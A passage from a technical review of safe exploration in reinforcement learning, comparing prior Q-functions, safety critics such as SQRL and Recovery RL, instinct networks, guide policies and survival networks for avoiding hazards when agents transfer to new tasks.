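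Optimal value functions for known failures also mark a state as dangerous only once the agent can no longer avoid failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines a dead end as a state from which failure is unavoidable, and shows that the optimal cost value is 0 in every safe state, because an agent that picks safe actions never reaches a dead end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) gives a reward of -1 for any step into a bad final state and 0 for everything else, so the optimal value in a dead end is exactly -1, even if the failure is still several steps away. This behavior is reasonable because an agent has no need to turn back from a hazard it can still avoid.

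$Q_P$ can also give an action a low value because it leads to a state where every action is flagged, but such a state is rarely a real dead end. An action that is best in every source task has an undesirability of 0 and is never flagged, so every action in a state can be flagged only if the best action differs between source tasks. This can happen at a harmless crossroads. If the four source goals are five steps away in four different corridors, each move leads towards one goal and away from the other three, and all four moves score about 0.40, above the grid's threshold of 0.35. With no positive pseudo-rewards nearby, the crossroads has a value of -0.1 or less, so $Q_P$ discourages moves into it.

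In a real dead end, the source tasks tend to agree. On a one-way ramp where the agent will crash at the end whatever it does, all actions are equally bad, so their advantages are 0 in every source task. The test therefore flags none of them, and the crash gets a pseudo-reward of 0. The test probably flags the step onto the ramp, because the source Q-values for that step include the coming crash. But recovering the reward subtracts the crash's contribution, which leaves the step with a pseudo-reward of -0.1, a tenth of what hitting a wall gets.

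That may still be enough to block the ramp, since the action filter compares each action with the mean for its state. If the other three moves have a value of 0, the mean is -0.025 and the filter rejects the ramp. If one of them hits a wall, the mean falls to -0.275 and the ramp passes. The dead-end methods avoid this problem because they attach the -1 to the failure itself, whether or not the agent had a better option, but they need somebody to label the failures first.

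### Hazards without a penalty

$Q_P$ therefore depends on the immediate reward that the source tasks gave for the hazard. The table compares four setups, where *V* is the best value in the state and the value after an episode ends is taken as 0.

| Treatment of the hazard in the source task | Q-value of the hazardous action | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays in place and loses 1 | $-1 + \gamma V$ | -1 |
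| The agent stays in place at no charge | $\gamma V$ | 0 |
| The episode ends and the agent loses 1 | -1 | -1 |
| The episode ends at no charge | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes the lava in Doan and colleagues' mazes. The selection test can easily flag the lava, but the recovered reward is 0, the same as for a harmless step, because the only harm was lost future reward. In a maze where lava is the only hazard, an exact $Q_P$ would contain no information about it.

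Yet Doan and colleagues found that their prior blocked many actions, so its values cannot all have been equal. The values may differ because the networks do not output 0 for the final state of an episode. When a step ends the episode, a DQN trains only on the reward for that step, so it never learns the values of the final state. If the network gives a lava cell about the same value as the floor around it, say 0.6, the recovered reward at a discount factor of 0.95 is 0 - 0.95 × 0.6 = -0.57. This is negative, as it should be for lava, but only because the network wrongly generalised the floor's value to the lava cell.

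Differences between the source mazes can also distort the recovered reward. Suppose one of them has a wall where the current maze has open floor. The old Q-value for moving there is based on the agent staying in place, but in the current maze the agent moves to the next cell. If that cell has a higher value in the old network, the recovered reward is negative for a harmless step.

An explicit penalty for entering lava would supply the missing signal, and changing how the source agents treat the end of an episode might too. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes deliberately setting the value after termination below zero, and reports that robots and simulated agents then learned tasks with badly designed rewards on which the usual value of zero had failed. If a source agent learned with such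 a value, *U*, stepping into lava would be worth $\gamma U$, and a recovery that counts the end as 0 would return this negative number, though this combination is untested.

The same question arises for Safety Gym, Karimpanal and colleagues' third environment. *Goal*, a page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, a package that includes the Safety Gym goal tasks, lists a reward for moving closer to the goal, which turns negative when the agent moves away, and a bonus for reaching it. Neither depends on the hazards. Karimpanal and colleagues do not mention adding a penalty for hitting hazards when they trained on their three source tasks. Without one, the recovered reward for driving into a hazard is just the progress made towards the goal, and it is hard to see how $Q_P$ would encode where the hazards are.

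### Positive pseudo-rewards

The cap limits the size of both positive and negative pseudo-rewards, but a pseudo-reward can still be positive. This can happen when the test flags a step onto an old goal. In the corridor from the selection example, the test flags a step to the right even though the fourth goal lies that way. If that goal is in the next cell, three tasks each contribute a recovered reward of -0.1, but the fourth contributes +1 at a weight of 0.16, so the pseudo-reward is about +0.075.

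In the new task, the old goal cell is ordinary floor, and the agent can step onto it repeatedly. If stepping back is not flagged, going back and forth has a value of about 0.77 in $Q_P$. The neighbouring cells receive part of this value, so every move away from the old goal looks worse than average. Setting positive pseudo-rewards to 0 would remove this effect without weakening the penalties.

Karimpanal and colleagues also describe a version of the method that seeks positive values deliberately. It looks for actions that are good in all the source tasks, by measuring how far each action's value exceeds that of the *worst* action in the state:

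$$w_i(s,a) = \left|\frac{Q_i^*(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}\right|$$

The agent then explores by choosing, with high probability, the action with the highest value in $Q_P$. The test used a version of the grid with an extra cell that gave a reward of 0.2 in every task and did not end the episode. The resulting prior led agents to that cell, and the approach appeared to succeed.

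They do not recommend following the prior in general, because an agent that keeps doing so may explore too little to learn its own task. In their test environment, if the extra cell gives a reward on every visit, stepping on and off it forever has a return of about 1.08, slightly more than the 1 for reaching the goal. An agent could therefore get a high return without completing the task. Avoiding bad actions is less restrictive, since it usually leaves several others to choose from.

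### Four altered floor plans

Karimpanal and colleagues tested whether an old $Q_P$ is at least a good starting point for learning a new prior when an environment, such as a building, changes. They made three new versions of the grid by adding or removing obstacles, and a fourth by shifting most obstacles two cells up and two to the right. For each version, they trained a new prior twice, once from scratch and once starting from the old one, and tracked the absolute TD error.

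The error fell over time in all cases. Starting from the old prior lowered the initial error considerably in the first three grids but raised it slightly in the one with shifted obstacles. They conclude that the prior transfers to some extent but not in general.

The earlier result about the content of $Q_P$ helps explain this. If all flagged actions have a pseudo-reward of -1 and the agent tries all actions equally often, a prior that starts at zero is wrong by 1 for every action flagged in the new grid. The old prior is wrong by 1 for every action flagged in only one of the two grids. The old prior therefore has a lower total error than the zero prior if more than half of the actions it penalises are still flagged. Adding a few obstacles leaves nearly all the old walls in place, while moving most of the walls two cells diagonally can easily push the share below half.

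This makes the TD error a rough measure of how much the two floor plans overlap, but a poor measure of safety. A wall missing from the prior and a wall that no longer exists count the same, although the first leads to collisions and the second only to detours or a blocked route. Karimpanal and colleagues did not report how many collisions an agent using the old prior has in an altered grid.

The adaptation also needs new source Q-functions. If the agent kept scoring actions with the old ones, it would never flag moves into a new wall, because moving into that cell was fine in all the earlier tasks. It would also keep penalising moves into a wall that had been removed. Karimpanal and colleagues show the correct flagged actions for each altered grid, which implies that they used Q-functions that fit the new floor plans. The agent has further accidents while learning these Q-functions, and the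 old prior does not remove the need to learn them.

An agent with several old Q-functions could try to identify which ones still apply. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) models the Q-functions of different tasks as correlated and keeps only the sources that help predict the target task's values. In simulations with a mixture of source tasks, this estimated the target's Q-function better than pooling all the sources, and transfer made the estimate worse less often. Guo also warns that two tasks may be incompatible even if they visit similar states and actions, because their rewards or dynamics may differ. But the method learns from a fixed dataset collected in the target task, so it can't prevent unsafe actions while that data is being collected.

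### Keeping the old behaviour safe

Adapting a network to a new environment can also cause catastrophic forgetting of the old one. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) keeps a policy provably safe on its source task while the policy learns a second task with different dynamics. The method starts from a trained policy and a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. It then uses these labels to list every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state.

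The method then looks for a range around each policy weight such that every combination of weights within these ranges remains safe in all the listed states. To check this, it computes a lower bound on the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has *m* safe actions and their total probability exceeds *m*/(*m* + 1), at least one of them is more probable than any unsafe action. For example, if three of four actions are safe, their total must exceed 75%. During training on the new task, the method clips any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

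Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, by moving the holes between the first and second task. They compared it with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task but does not forbid them. These are the averages over ten runs, after training on the second task:

| Method | Old task: states at risk where the policy picks a safe action | Old task: episodes without a violation | Old task: reward | New task: success rate |
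|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

A policy that was wrong in only 12% of the states at risk still fell into a hole in nine episodes out of ten. In a second grid, where the agent collects apples, some of them poisoned, all three methods completed every episode of the old task without a violation, but only SafeAdapt chose a safe action in every state at risk. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt stayed safe but performed modestly worse on the new task when the lake was 8 by 8 cells.

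The guarantee covers only the old task. If a hole moves, the policy provably avoids the hole's old position but has to learn the new one by falling in. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, which it does not do while exploring. The method requires a finite set of states, and the permitted ranges may not contain a good policy for the new task.

Karimpanal and colleagues instead try to protect the agent during the new task, without labels or proof. Retraining $Q_P$ for a changed building overwrites what was learned about the old layout, but the agent only has to keep a copy of the earlier $Q_P$ in case the building changes back.

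Safety during the new task can also be proved, given a stronger starting point. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious but mediocre policy, obtained for instance from a simulator or existing data. Their agent learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics, explores optimistically and falls back on the cautious policy when necessary. They prove that it stays safe throughout learning and eventually finds an optimal policy. The source tasks in the grid provide no such fallback, because each source policy was trained to reach its own goal and the prior extracted from these policies only ranks actions.

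## Value functions trained on recorded failures

Task rewards can be used to identify hazards only if the source tasks penalised them. A more direct approach is to record which states were failures and train a separate value function, called a safety critic, on those records. It predicts how likely an action is to lead to a failure, whatever reward the action brings. The failures can come from a source task in which they do little harm, such as one run in a simulator or with a person standing by.

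*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this idea, called Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). The agent first learns a safety critic and a policy together on the source task. It then starts the target task with that policy and uses the critic to filter the policy's actions.

### From a label to a forecast

SQRL needs a failure indicator, $\mathcal{I}(s)$, which is 1 if a state is a failure and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this is much easier to provide than a full safety specification. Someone or something must be able to recognise that a walking robot has fallen, but nobody has to work out in advance which combinations of joint angles will topple it. A failure ends the episode in both the source and the target task.

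The indicator describes only the present state, and a robot that is tipping over has not fallen yet. To learn about failures that lie ahead, the critic uses a version of the Q-learning equation with the failure label in place of the reward:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

A failure state has a value of 1. In any other state, an action's value is the average value of the next state-action pair, (*s'*, *a'*), multiplied by a separate discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. The critic predicts failures under one particular policy, π, because *a'* is the action π takes in *s'*. Ordinary Q-learning would instead assume the best possible next action.

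The safety discount was 0.7 by default. An action that leads straight into a failure then has a value of 0.7, and one that makes a failure inevitable two steps later has a value of 0.49. At six steps the value is 0.118, and at seven it is 0.082. The filter rejects values above 0.1, so it can recognise an inevitable failure up to six steps ahead. (This is own arithmetic, as are the other worked examples below.)

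When a one-way ramp ends in a crash, an exact prior Q-function rates the step onto the ramp at only -0.1. A safety critic rates that step at 0.34 if the crash comes three steps later. The critic also detects lava that ends an episode without a penalty, because the failure label doesn't depend on the reward.

### Whose failures to predict

The critic needs many examples of failure, and an untrained policy that acts at random provides plenty. But training on this data makes the critic too pessimistic, because even a careful action looks dangerous if the agent does something reckless right after it.

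Suppose the agent steps onto a cell with lava on one side and open floor on the other three. If it then moves at random, it has a 25% chance of stepping into the lava, so the first step has a value of at least 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.12. The filter would reject the step, although the agent could safely walk past the lava. If the agent instead follows a policy that never steps into lava, the value is 0 and the filter passes the step.

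SQRL therefore trains the critic on a policy that the critic itself constrains. If π is the task policy and ε is the risk threshold, the filtered policy is:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent keeps the task policy's relative preferences among the permitted actions and never takes the others. In the published pseudocode, it alternates between improving its task policy without the filter and recording a few episodes with the filter on. It stores the filtered episodes in a small, separate replay memory, so that the critic trains on data close to the current behaviour. While recording these episodes, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, since these are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

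The implementation departs from the theory in one way, by drawing the next action *a'* from the *unfiltered* policy when it computes the critic's training target. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that early in training the critic predicts that most actions will fail, so the filter would wrongly reject most of the safe ones. In the lava example, this choice makes the value 0.12 again until the task policy has learned to avoid lava without the filter. By then the filtered and unfiltered policies behave much alike, so the departure probably matters most early in pre-training.

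### Filtering and fine-tuning

Robots usually have continuous actions, such as target positions for each joint, so the agent can't check every option. Instead, it draws candidate actions from its policy, discards those above the risk threshold and samples one of the rest, favoring those more likely under the policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

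A filter alone does not teach the policy to stop proposing dangerous actions, as the blocked Pong agent showed. SQRL adds a penalty to the objective for the target task:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(s,a) - \alpha\big(\log \pi(a' \mid s) - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\big) + \nu\big(\varepsilon - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a')\big)\Big]$$

Here *a* is the action the agent executes after filtering, and *a'* is an action drawn from the policy before filtering. The middle term keeps the policy random enough to explore, where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the desired level of randomness. This term comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm for continuous actions that SQRL builds on. The last term lowers the objective when the proposed action is riskier than the threshold. Its weight ν grows while the policy proposes such actions and shrinks once it proposes safer ones.

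The pseudocode for this phase updates the policy but not the critic, although elsewhere the paper describes a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy. A fixed critic retains what it learned from past failures but cannot learn about hazards that appear only in the target task.

### What a risk of 0.1 means

A threshold of 0.1 can permit a policy that fails in far more than one episode in ten, because the discount reduces the weight of future failures. Consider a policy that has a 4.8% chance of failing at each step. With a safety discount of 0.7, all its actions have a value of 0.1, which the filter permits. But over an episode of 100 steps, the policy has a 99% chance of failing.

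Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL* that with a discount of 1, the value is the probability that the policy will ever fail, provided that episodes end at the first failure. This is easier to interpret, but it makes pessimism a bigger problem. If the policy had a small chance of failing in every state, every action would get a high value, and the filter could no longer tell dangerous actions from routine ones. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately use the discount to limit how far back a failure affects earlier values.

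They tune both the discount and the threshold on the source task, because trying settings on the target task would be unsafe. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared safety critics with the known safe states of a double integrator, a simple system in which the agent controls an object's acceleration. SQRL's training rule largely captured the correct states, but how well it separated safe states from unsafe ones depended heavily on the threshold.

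The threshold also gives some users a useful way to control how much risk the agent takes. In one SQRL experiment, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. With random noise added to its movements, it took the longer route at a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge at 0.2.

### Three simulated tests

That environment, called the drunk spider, was the simplest of three. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second on the source task and had to reach 0.4 on the target task. Falling over counted as a failure. A variant of the target task kept the speed at 0.3 and raised the friction of the feet by 25%, to test whether the critic still helps when the dynamics change. In the third environment, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom learned to turn a cube 90 degrees,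 then had to turn it 135 degrees on the target task. Dropping the cube counted as a failure.

The most informative comparison is with SAC without a safety critic. That agent also trained on the source task and started the target task with the policy it had learned there, so any difference between the two comes from the critic and not from having practised. Srinivasan and colleagues plotted returns and cumulative failures as curves and gave only a few rates in numbers:

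| Target task | Failures with SQRL | Failures with SAC alone | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk spider | Fell 1% of the time | More than with SQRL | High for all methods |
| Minitaur, faster walking | Fell about 5% of the time | About three times as many | SQRL reached the faster speed |
| Cube, larger turn | Fewest drops of all methods | More than with SQRL | SAC did better than SQRL |

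The other baselines used the same two training phases. Worst Cases Policy Gradients learns a distribution over returns and optimises for the lowest returns. Ensemble SAC combines several reward critics into a cautious estimate. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) applies the safety limit in each policy update, and risk-sensitive Q-learning subtracts the estimated risk from the reward. SQRL had fewer failures than these methods, and Srinivasan and colleagues claim better task performance than earlier methods on one task.

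The critic also made learning steadier. SAC's performance sometimes dropped sharply, mostly when new behaviour ended an episode early, while SQRL's exploration stayed largely within safe behaviour. On the cube task, however, SQRL earned less reward than SAC because the filter restricted the agent's actions.

These rates cover only the target task. The agents first trained on a source task, where they could fail freely, for 50,000 steps with the drunk spider, 500,000 with Minitaur and a million with the cube. Those failures do no harm in simulation. On a real robot, the benefit would depend on how many later tasks reuse the critic and on how much less harm failures do in the source task than in later ones.

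### When the new policy behaves differently

A safety critic predicts failures under the policy it was trained on, but training on the target task is meant to produce a different policy. For example, if a robot learned to walk slowly, its critic's value for a long stride may reflect what happens when a slow, stable gait follows. If the robot now takes another long stride instead, the prediction no longer applies.

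Srinivasan and colleagues offer a proof that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning stays within the risk threshold. It rests on four assumptions, which they do not impose in the experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any step that can lead to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The source task's data covers all states and actions that occur in the target task.
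- Every safe state has at least one action that can lead to another safe state.

They add that filtering works even for a policy that was trained separately, because the result will be at least as safe as the policy behind the critic. This does not hold in general. Suppose the old policy always acts safely after the current action, and one available action has a 14% chance of causing a failure immediately. With a discount factor of 0.7, the critic correctly gives this action a value of 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 allows it. If the new task rewards the action, the new policy can take it at every step, and the filter will allow it each time. The policy's true discounted risk is then about 0.25, well over the threshold.

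The example satisfies the second assumption, since 14% is above 10%, but the critic discounts the risk before the filter compares it with the threshold. The formal argument avoids part of the problem by evaluating each new policy with its own up-to-date critic, which the pseudocode does not do.

The third assumption is even harder to meet. A faster robot will reach speeds and postures that never occurred while it walked slowly. A neural network's output for such unfamiliar inputs can be too high or too low. Srinivasan and colleagues list these inputs as a topic for future work.

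One remedy is to keep training the critic. In Recovery RL, the agent has two policies, one that pursues the task and one that minimises the estimated risk. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over for that step. The critic trains on data from the two policies acting together, so it predicts the failures of their combined behaviour. Its training starts with recorded transitions that include violations, which may come from supervised demonstrations or from the robot's accidents on other tasks. The records don't need to show any task being completed.

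Recovery RL also differs from SQRL in how it treats dangerous actions proposed by the task policy. SQRL penalises them, while Recovery RL stores the *proposed* action with the outcome of the action the recovery policy took. The task policy is therefore trained as if stepping towards the lava moved the agent back to safety, and it can learn whether such a step is worthwhile without a safety term in its objective. Thananjeyan and colleagues report a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best earlier method in six simulated environments, and three times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

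Another remedy is to train the critic to give conservative safety estimates. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) do this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* and prove an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. They also analyse the resulting trade-off between safety and policy improvement. SQRL, by contrast, tries to reduce pessimism. Conservative estimates are reasonable when missing a hazard is far worse than blocking a route, but the agent will not learn what lies beyond the routes it can't take.

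### Labels compared with task rewards

Safety critics and the prior Q-function of Karimpanal and colleagues both use earlier experience to rate actions. A critic can learn from a single source task but needs a label for each failure, whereas the prior Q-function needs several source tasks that penalised the hazard. For someone designing the source tasks from scratch, labelling failures takes little more effort than penalising them, and the labels remain usable when rewards change. A critic cannot be trained if only the old Q-functions survive.

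A critic's value is a discounted chance of failure, so one threshold can apply in every state. The filter can pass every action in the middle of an open floor and reject every action at the edge of a cliff. The prior Q-function's filter instead compares each action's value with the mean for its state, so at least one action always passes. It also rejects at least one action unless all have the same value, even if the differences come from small errors in the network.

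An exact prior Q-function changes less than the critic does when the agent's behaviour changes, because it reflects the immediate penalty, which does not depend on what the agent does next. Hitting a wall, for example, is equally bad for a fast and a slow robot. The immediate penalty is enough in a grid, where the agent can stop at any time. A vehicle that needs several steps to brake must start braking earlier, so it needs the critic's forecast, even though that forecast depends on a policy.

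No experiment in these papers compares the two approaches directly. Their results come from different environments with different definitions of failure, so SQRL's low fall rates are not evidence that labels work better than recovered rewards.

### Transferring an instinct

Some methods carry over a policy instead of a value function. A value function can rate any action the agent proposes, whereas a policy supplies the agent with an action of its own. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, use such a policy as an "instinct" that can override the one learning the task. The instinct network sees the state and the proposed action $a^P$, and outputs an alternative action $a^I$ and a number *m* between 0 and 1. The agent executes a mixture of the two:

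$$a = m\,a^P + (1-m)\,a^I$$

The learning policy has full control at *m* = 1, and the instinct has full control at *m* = 0. Intermediate values allow partial corrections, such as a slight turn away from a hazard.

To train the instinct, Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach a goal in a version of Safety Gym without hazards. They then froze this policy, added 24 hazard zones to the map and let the instinct learn to keep it out of them. The frozen policy was good at reaching the goal and took no notice of hazards, so the instinct got plenty of practice. Its reward was:

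$$r_I = (1 - hH)\,m\,r_t\,D$$

Here *h* is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, $r_t$ is the progress towards the goal, and the constants *H* and *D* are 100 and 15. Outside the hazards, the instinct's reward is 15 times the agent's progress, scaled by *m*, so it gets the most reward by leaving a successful policy alone. Inside a hazard, it loses 1,485 times the agent's progress, also scaled by *m*.

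The formula fails to penalize hazards in two cases. If the agent moves away from the goal inside a hazard, both $r_t$ and the first factor are negative, so the instinct gets a large positive reward. This should be rare as long as the frozen policy heads for the goal. The penalty is also zero at *m* = 0, when the instinct has full control, so the instinct receives no penalty for staying in a hazard. Using a failure label directly, as SQRL does, avoids both problems.

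Grbic and Risi then paired the trained instinct with a new, random policy on two other tasks. In one, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight hazards. In the other, it had to cross a field of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. They compared this combination with a policy that started from scratch and with one that had practised on the goal task but had no instinct.

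Over ten training runs on the button task, the agent with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions per run, or about one per hundred episodes (each run had 300 rounds of 215 episodes). Both baselines had substantially more collisions on both tasks, though practice alone also reduced them. The final policies performed about equally well on the box task, but the agent with the instinct moved more cautiously on the button task and scored slightly less. Sometimes it could not move at all because hazards blocked the way to the button.

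Grbic and Risi's method differs from SQRL in that their instinct produces a safer action itself, while SQRL has to find one among the policy's own proposals. They describe SQRL's critic as pre-trained on a random policy and suitable for discrete actions, but the SQRL paper avoids training on random behaviour and tests the critic on continuous control.

### A safe guide

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) transfer a "guide" policy trained in a controlled environment that provides a cost for unsafe events but no task reward. The guide learns to keep its expected cost below a limit while moving around as much as possible, with a bonus for the distance covered at each step. Without this bonus, the guide was also safe, but it explored a much smaller area, and the agents it later helped took longer to find good policies.

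On the target task, a new policy, the student, learns from the task reward plus a bonus for actions the guide would be likely to take:

$$r'' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight β is high while the student exceeds the cost limit and falls once the student is safe, which leaves the student free to pursue the task. The student starts each episode in control, but after the first unsafe event the guide takes over until the episode ends.

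Since the handover happens only after an unsafe event, the method can't prevent the first one. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' definition of safety, which requires the average cost per episode to stay below a limit and so allows a few unsafe actions. That definition suits a robot that may occasionally brush against a vase, but not one that can fall off a roof, since a single fall could destroy it.

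The method was tested in three Safety Gym environments, ranging from one fixed hazard to eight randomly placed hazards, with ten runs each. Only the guide with the handover rule and EGPO stayed within the cost limit throughout training. EGPO used an expert policy already trained on the target task, and the policy it learned was not safe without that expert. CPO and a version of SAC with a cost limit exceeded the limit early in training when they started from scratch, and in the hardest environment they never got below it.

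Starting these two algorithms from a pre-trained policy did not make them safe and sometimes made things worse. The starting policy was safe, but it changed as soon as the agent began to train on the new reward. Like the Pong results, this supports keeping safety knowledge outside the network that learns the task.

The results also depended on how the guide and student shared control. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy. A student that collected all the data itself eventually became safe but exceeded the limit early in training. Gradually shifting control from guide to student was not reliably safe in the two harder environments.

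Yang and colleagues prove that a guide safe in the source task is also safe in the target task, but only if the guide's observations contain everything relevant to the cost and the target's cost limit is no stricter than the source's. The guide does not need to observe the goal, so it can serve many tasks. If the hazards or the cost function change, the proof no longer applies, and Yang and colleagues recommend using a different method.

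## Building the bias into deep Q-network training

While a DQN agent learns the target task, a prior Q-function or safety critic can influence its choice of actions, the contents of its replay memory or the network's training targets. The prior can also be a separate network whose values the agent adds to its own. If the prior only controls which actions the agent takes, the agent's value estimates for the forbidden actions remain uncorrected.

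### Filtering the agent's choice

Karimpanal and colleagues control the choice of action. Their action filter looks up the proposed action in $Q_P$ and compares its value with the mean over all actions in that state. If the value is below the mean, the filter rejects the action and draws random replacements until one passes. It applies at each step with the bias probability ρ, which they set to 0.95 in all three test environments. In a DQN, the procedure looks like this:

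```
for each step of the target task:
    with probability epsilon: a = random action
    otherwise:                a = action with the highest Q(s, a)

    with probability rho:
        m = mean of Q_P(s, a') over all actions a'
        while Q_P(s, a) < m:
            a = random action

    execute a, observe r and s'
    store (s, a, r, s') in the replay memory
    train Q on a random batch from the memory
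```

This version corrects an error in the published pseudocode, where the loop checks one variable but redraws another, so it would never end if copied literally. The corrected loop ends because at least one action is always at or above the mean. In practice, the comparison needs a small tolerance, since rounding can push the mean of several equal values slightly above all of them. Redrawing until an action passes is the same as picking at random among the actions that pass.

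Karimpanal and colleagues are not entirely clear about which actions the filter should check. Their pseudocode takes a proposed exploratory action as input, which under epsilon-greedy exploration means a random one, but their text describes disallowing any undesirable action the agent suggests during learning. The code above follows the text. To follow the pseudocode instead, the agent would run the filter only after drawing a random action.

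The difference is large once epsilon has decayed. In the island environment, epsilon falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.1. At 0.1, the filter checks 95% of all steps if it covers every proposed action, but only 9.5% if it covers only random actions. (These percentages and the calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.) If epsilon shrinks by 5% per episode, it reaches 0.1 after 45 of the 2,000 episodes, and the narrower filter would leave about 90% of steps unchecked for the rest of training.

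Checking every proposal also has a drawback, because the filter replaces a rejected action with a random permitted one. Suppose the agent has learned that left is the best safe move, but its network still rates a move into the water higher. The filter rejects that move but may not choose left. For greedy proposals, it would make more sense to take the permitted action with the highest value in the agent's own Q-function.

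Earlier knowledge can also adjust the greedy choice without overriding it. In *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) extract logical rules from policies that a DQN learned in small grids, such as picking up a key if it has the same colour as the door. In a larger grid, their agent favours the recommended actions when it explores and rescales its Q-values when it acts greedily. Both effects fade as epsilon decays. Fading suits their aim of faster learning, because the agent needs fewer hints as its estimates improve. The same schedule is less suitable for a safety filter, which would disappear whether or not the agent had learned to avoid the hazards.

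### What the mean rule lets through

Karimpanal and colleagues chose the mean so that exploratory actions would be better than average, but a harmful action can still pass the filter if another action is much worse. Suppose the four actions in a state have values of -1, -0.3, 0 and 0 in $Q_P$. The mean is -0.325, so the filter rejects the first action and passes the second. If the first action's value were 0, the mean would be -0.075 and the filter would reject the second.

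If one of four actions has a value of -1 and two have a value of 0, the fourth passes when its value is at least -1/3. In a corridor with a wall on either side, two actions have a value of -1. If a third has a value of 0, the fourth passes when its value is at least -2/3. So the filter passes more of the milder hazards in places where the agent has fewer safe moves.

Karimpanal and colleagues mention that other thresholds are possible. A very high one would limit exploration, while a very low one would make little use of the prior. Either would still vary by state if set relative to the mean. A fixed cutoff, such as -0.2, would reject both bad actions in the example and leave the agent free in states where no action is bad. If no action passed, the agent could take the one with the highest value, as SQRL does with its safety critic. An exact $Q_P$ usually equals the capped pseudo-reward,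 so its values are comparable across states. But the designer would have to choose a cutoff that suits the size of the rewards, which the mean rule makes unnecessary.

### A survival network

Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled Learning of Environment Characteristics for Safe Exploration*, use earlier knowledge at several points in the loop at once. They give the example of a warehouse that loses many drones to crashes during training and would lose more each time the objective changed. To avoid this, their agent learns two Q-functions on its first task. A survival network trains on rewards that come from the environment, such as the penalty for a crash, and a task network trains on rewards for doing the job. The agent's overall estimate is their sum:

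$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{survival}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)$$

When the task changes, the agent keeps the survival network as it is and trains a new task network. Before this training starts, the survival network controls the agent for a while and fills the replay memory with the resulting transitions. During training, it supplies a subset of safe actions, and the agent chooses its random actions from that subset.

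This requires someone to separate the two kinds of reward. Van Molle and colleagues suggest treating negative rewards as part of the environment and positive ones as part of the task. That works for an agent that loses reward only by falling off a cliff. In Karimpanal and colleagues' grid, it would also send the survival network the penalty for ordinary steps, which are not hazards. Once the rewards are separated, a single source task is enough, whereas the undesirability test needs at least two.

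The experiment used an 11-by-11 grid. At the start of each episode, every cell except the agent's own had a 15% chance of receiving an obstacle and a 5% chance of receiving a collectible item, which gives an average of about 18 obstacles and 6 items. The items came in two colours. The first task was to collect as many items of one colour as possible, and the second was to do the same with the other colour. Each item of the task's colour gave a reward of +1. Whenever the agent took an item, a new one of the same colour appeared elsewhere. Hitting an obstacle gave a reward of -1 and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 50 steps.

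Van Molle and colleagues compared three agents on the second task:

| Agent | Networks at the start | Replay memory at the start | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One new network | Random moves | Epsilon-greedy, with epsilon falling from 1 to 0.1 |
| Transfer | The network from the first task | Moves made while performing the first task | Always the highest-valued action |
| Decoupled | The old survival network and a new task network | Moves chosen by the survival network | Epsilon-greedy, with random actions limited to the safe subset |

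The memory held 10,000 transitions. Obstacles occupied 15% of the cells, so filling the memory with random moves would probably cause on the order of a thousand crashes before the naive agent started to learn. A working survival network can avoid most of these crashes.

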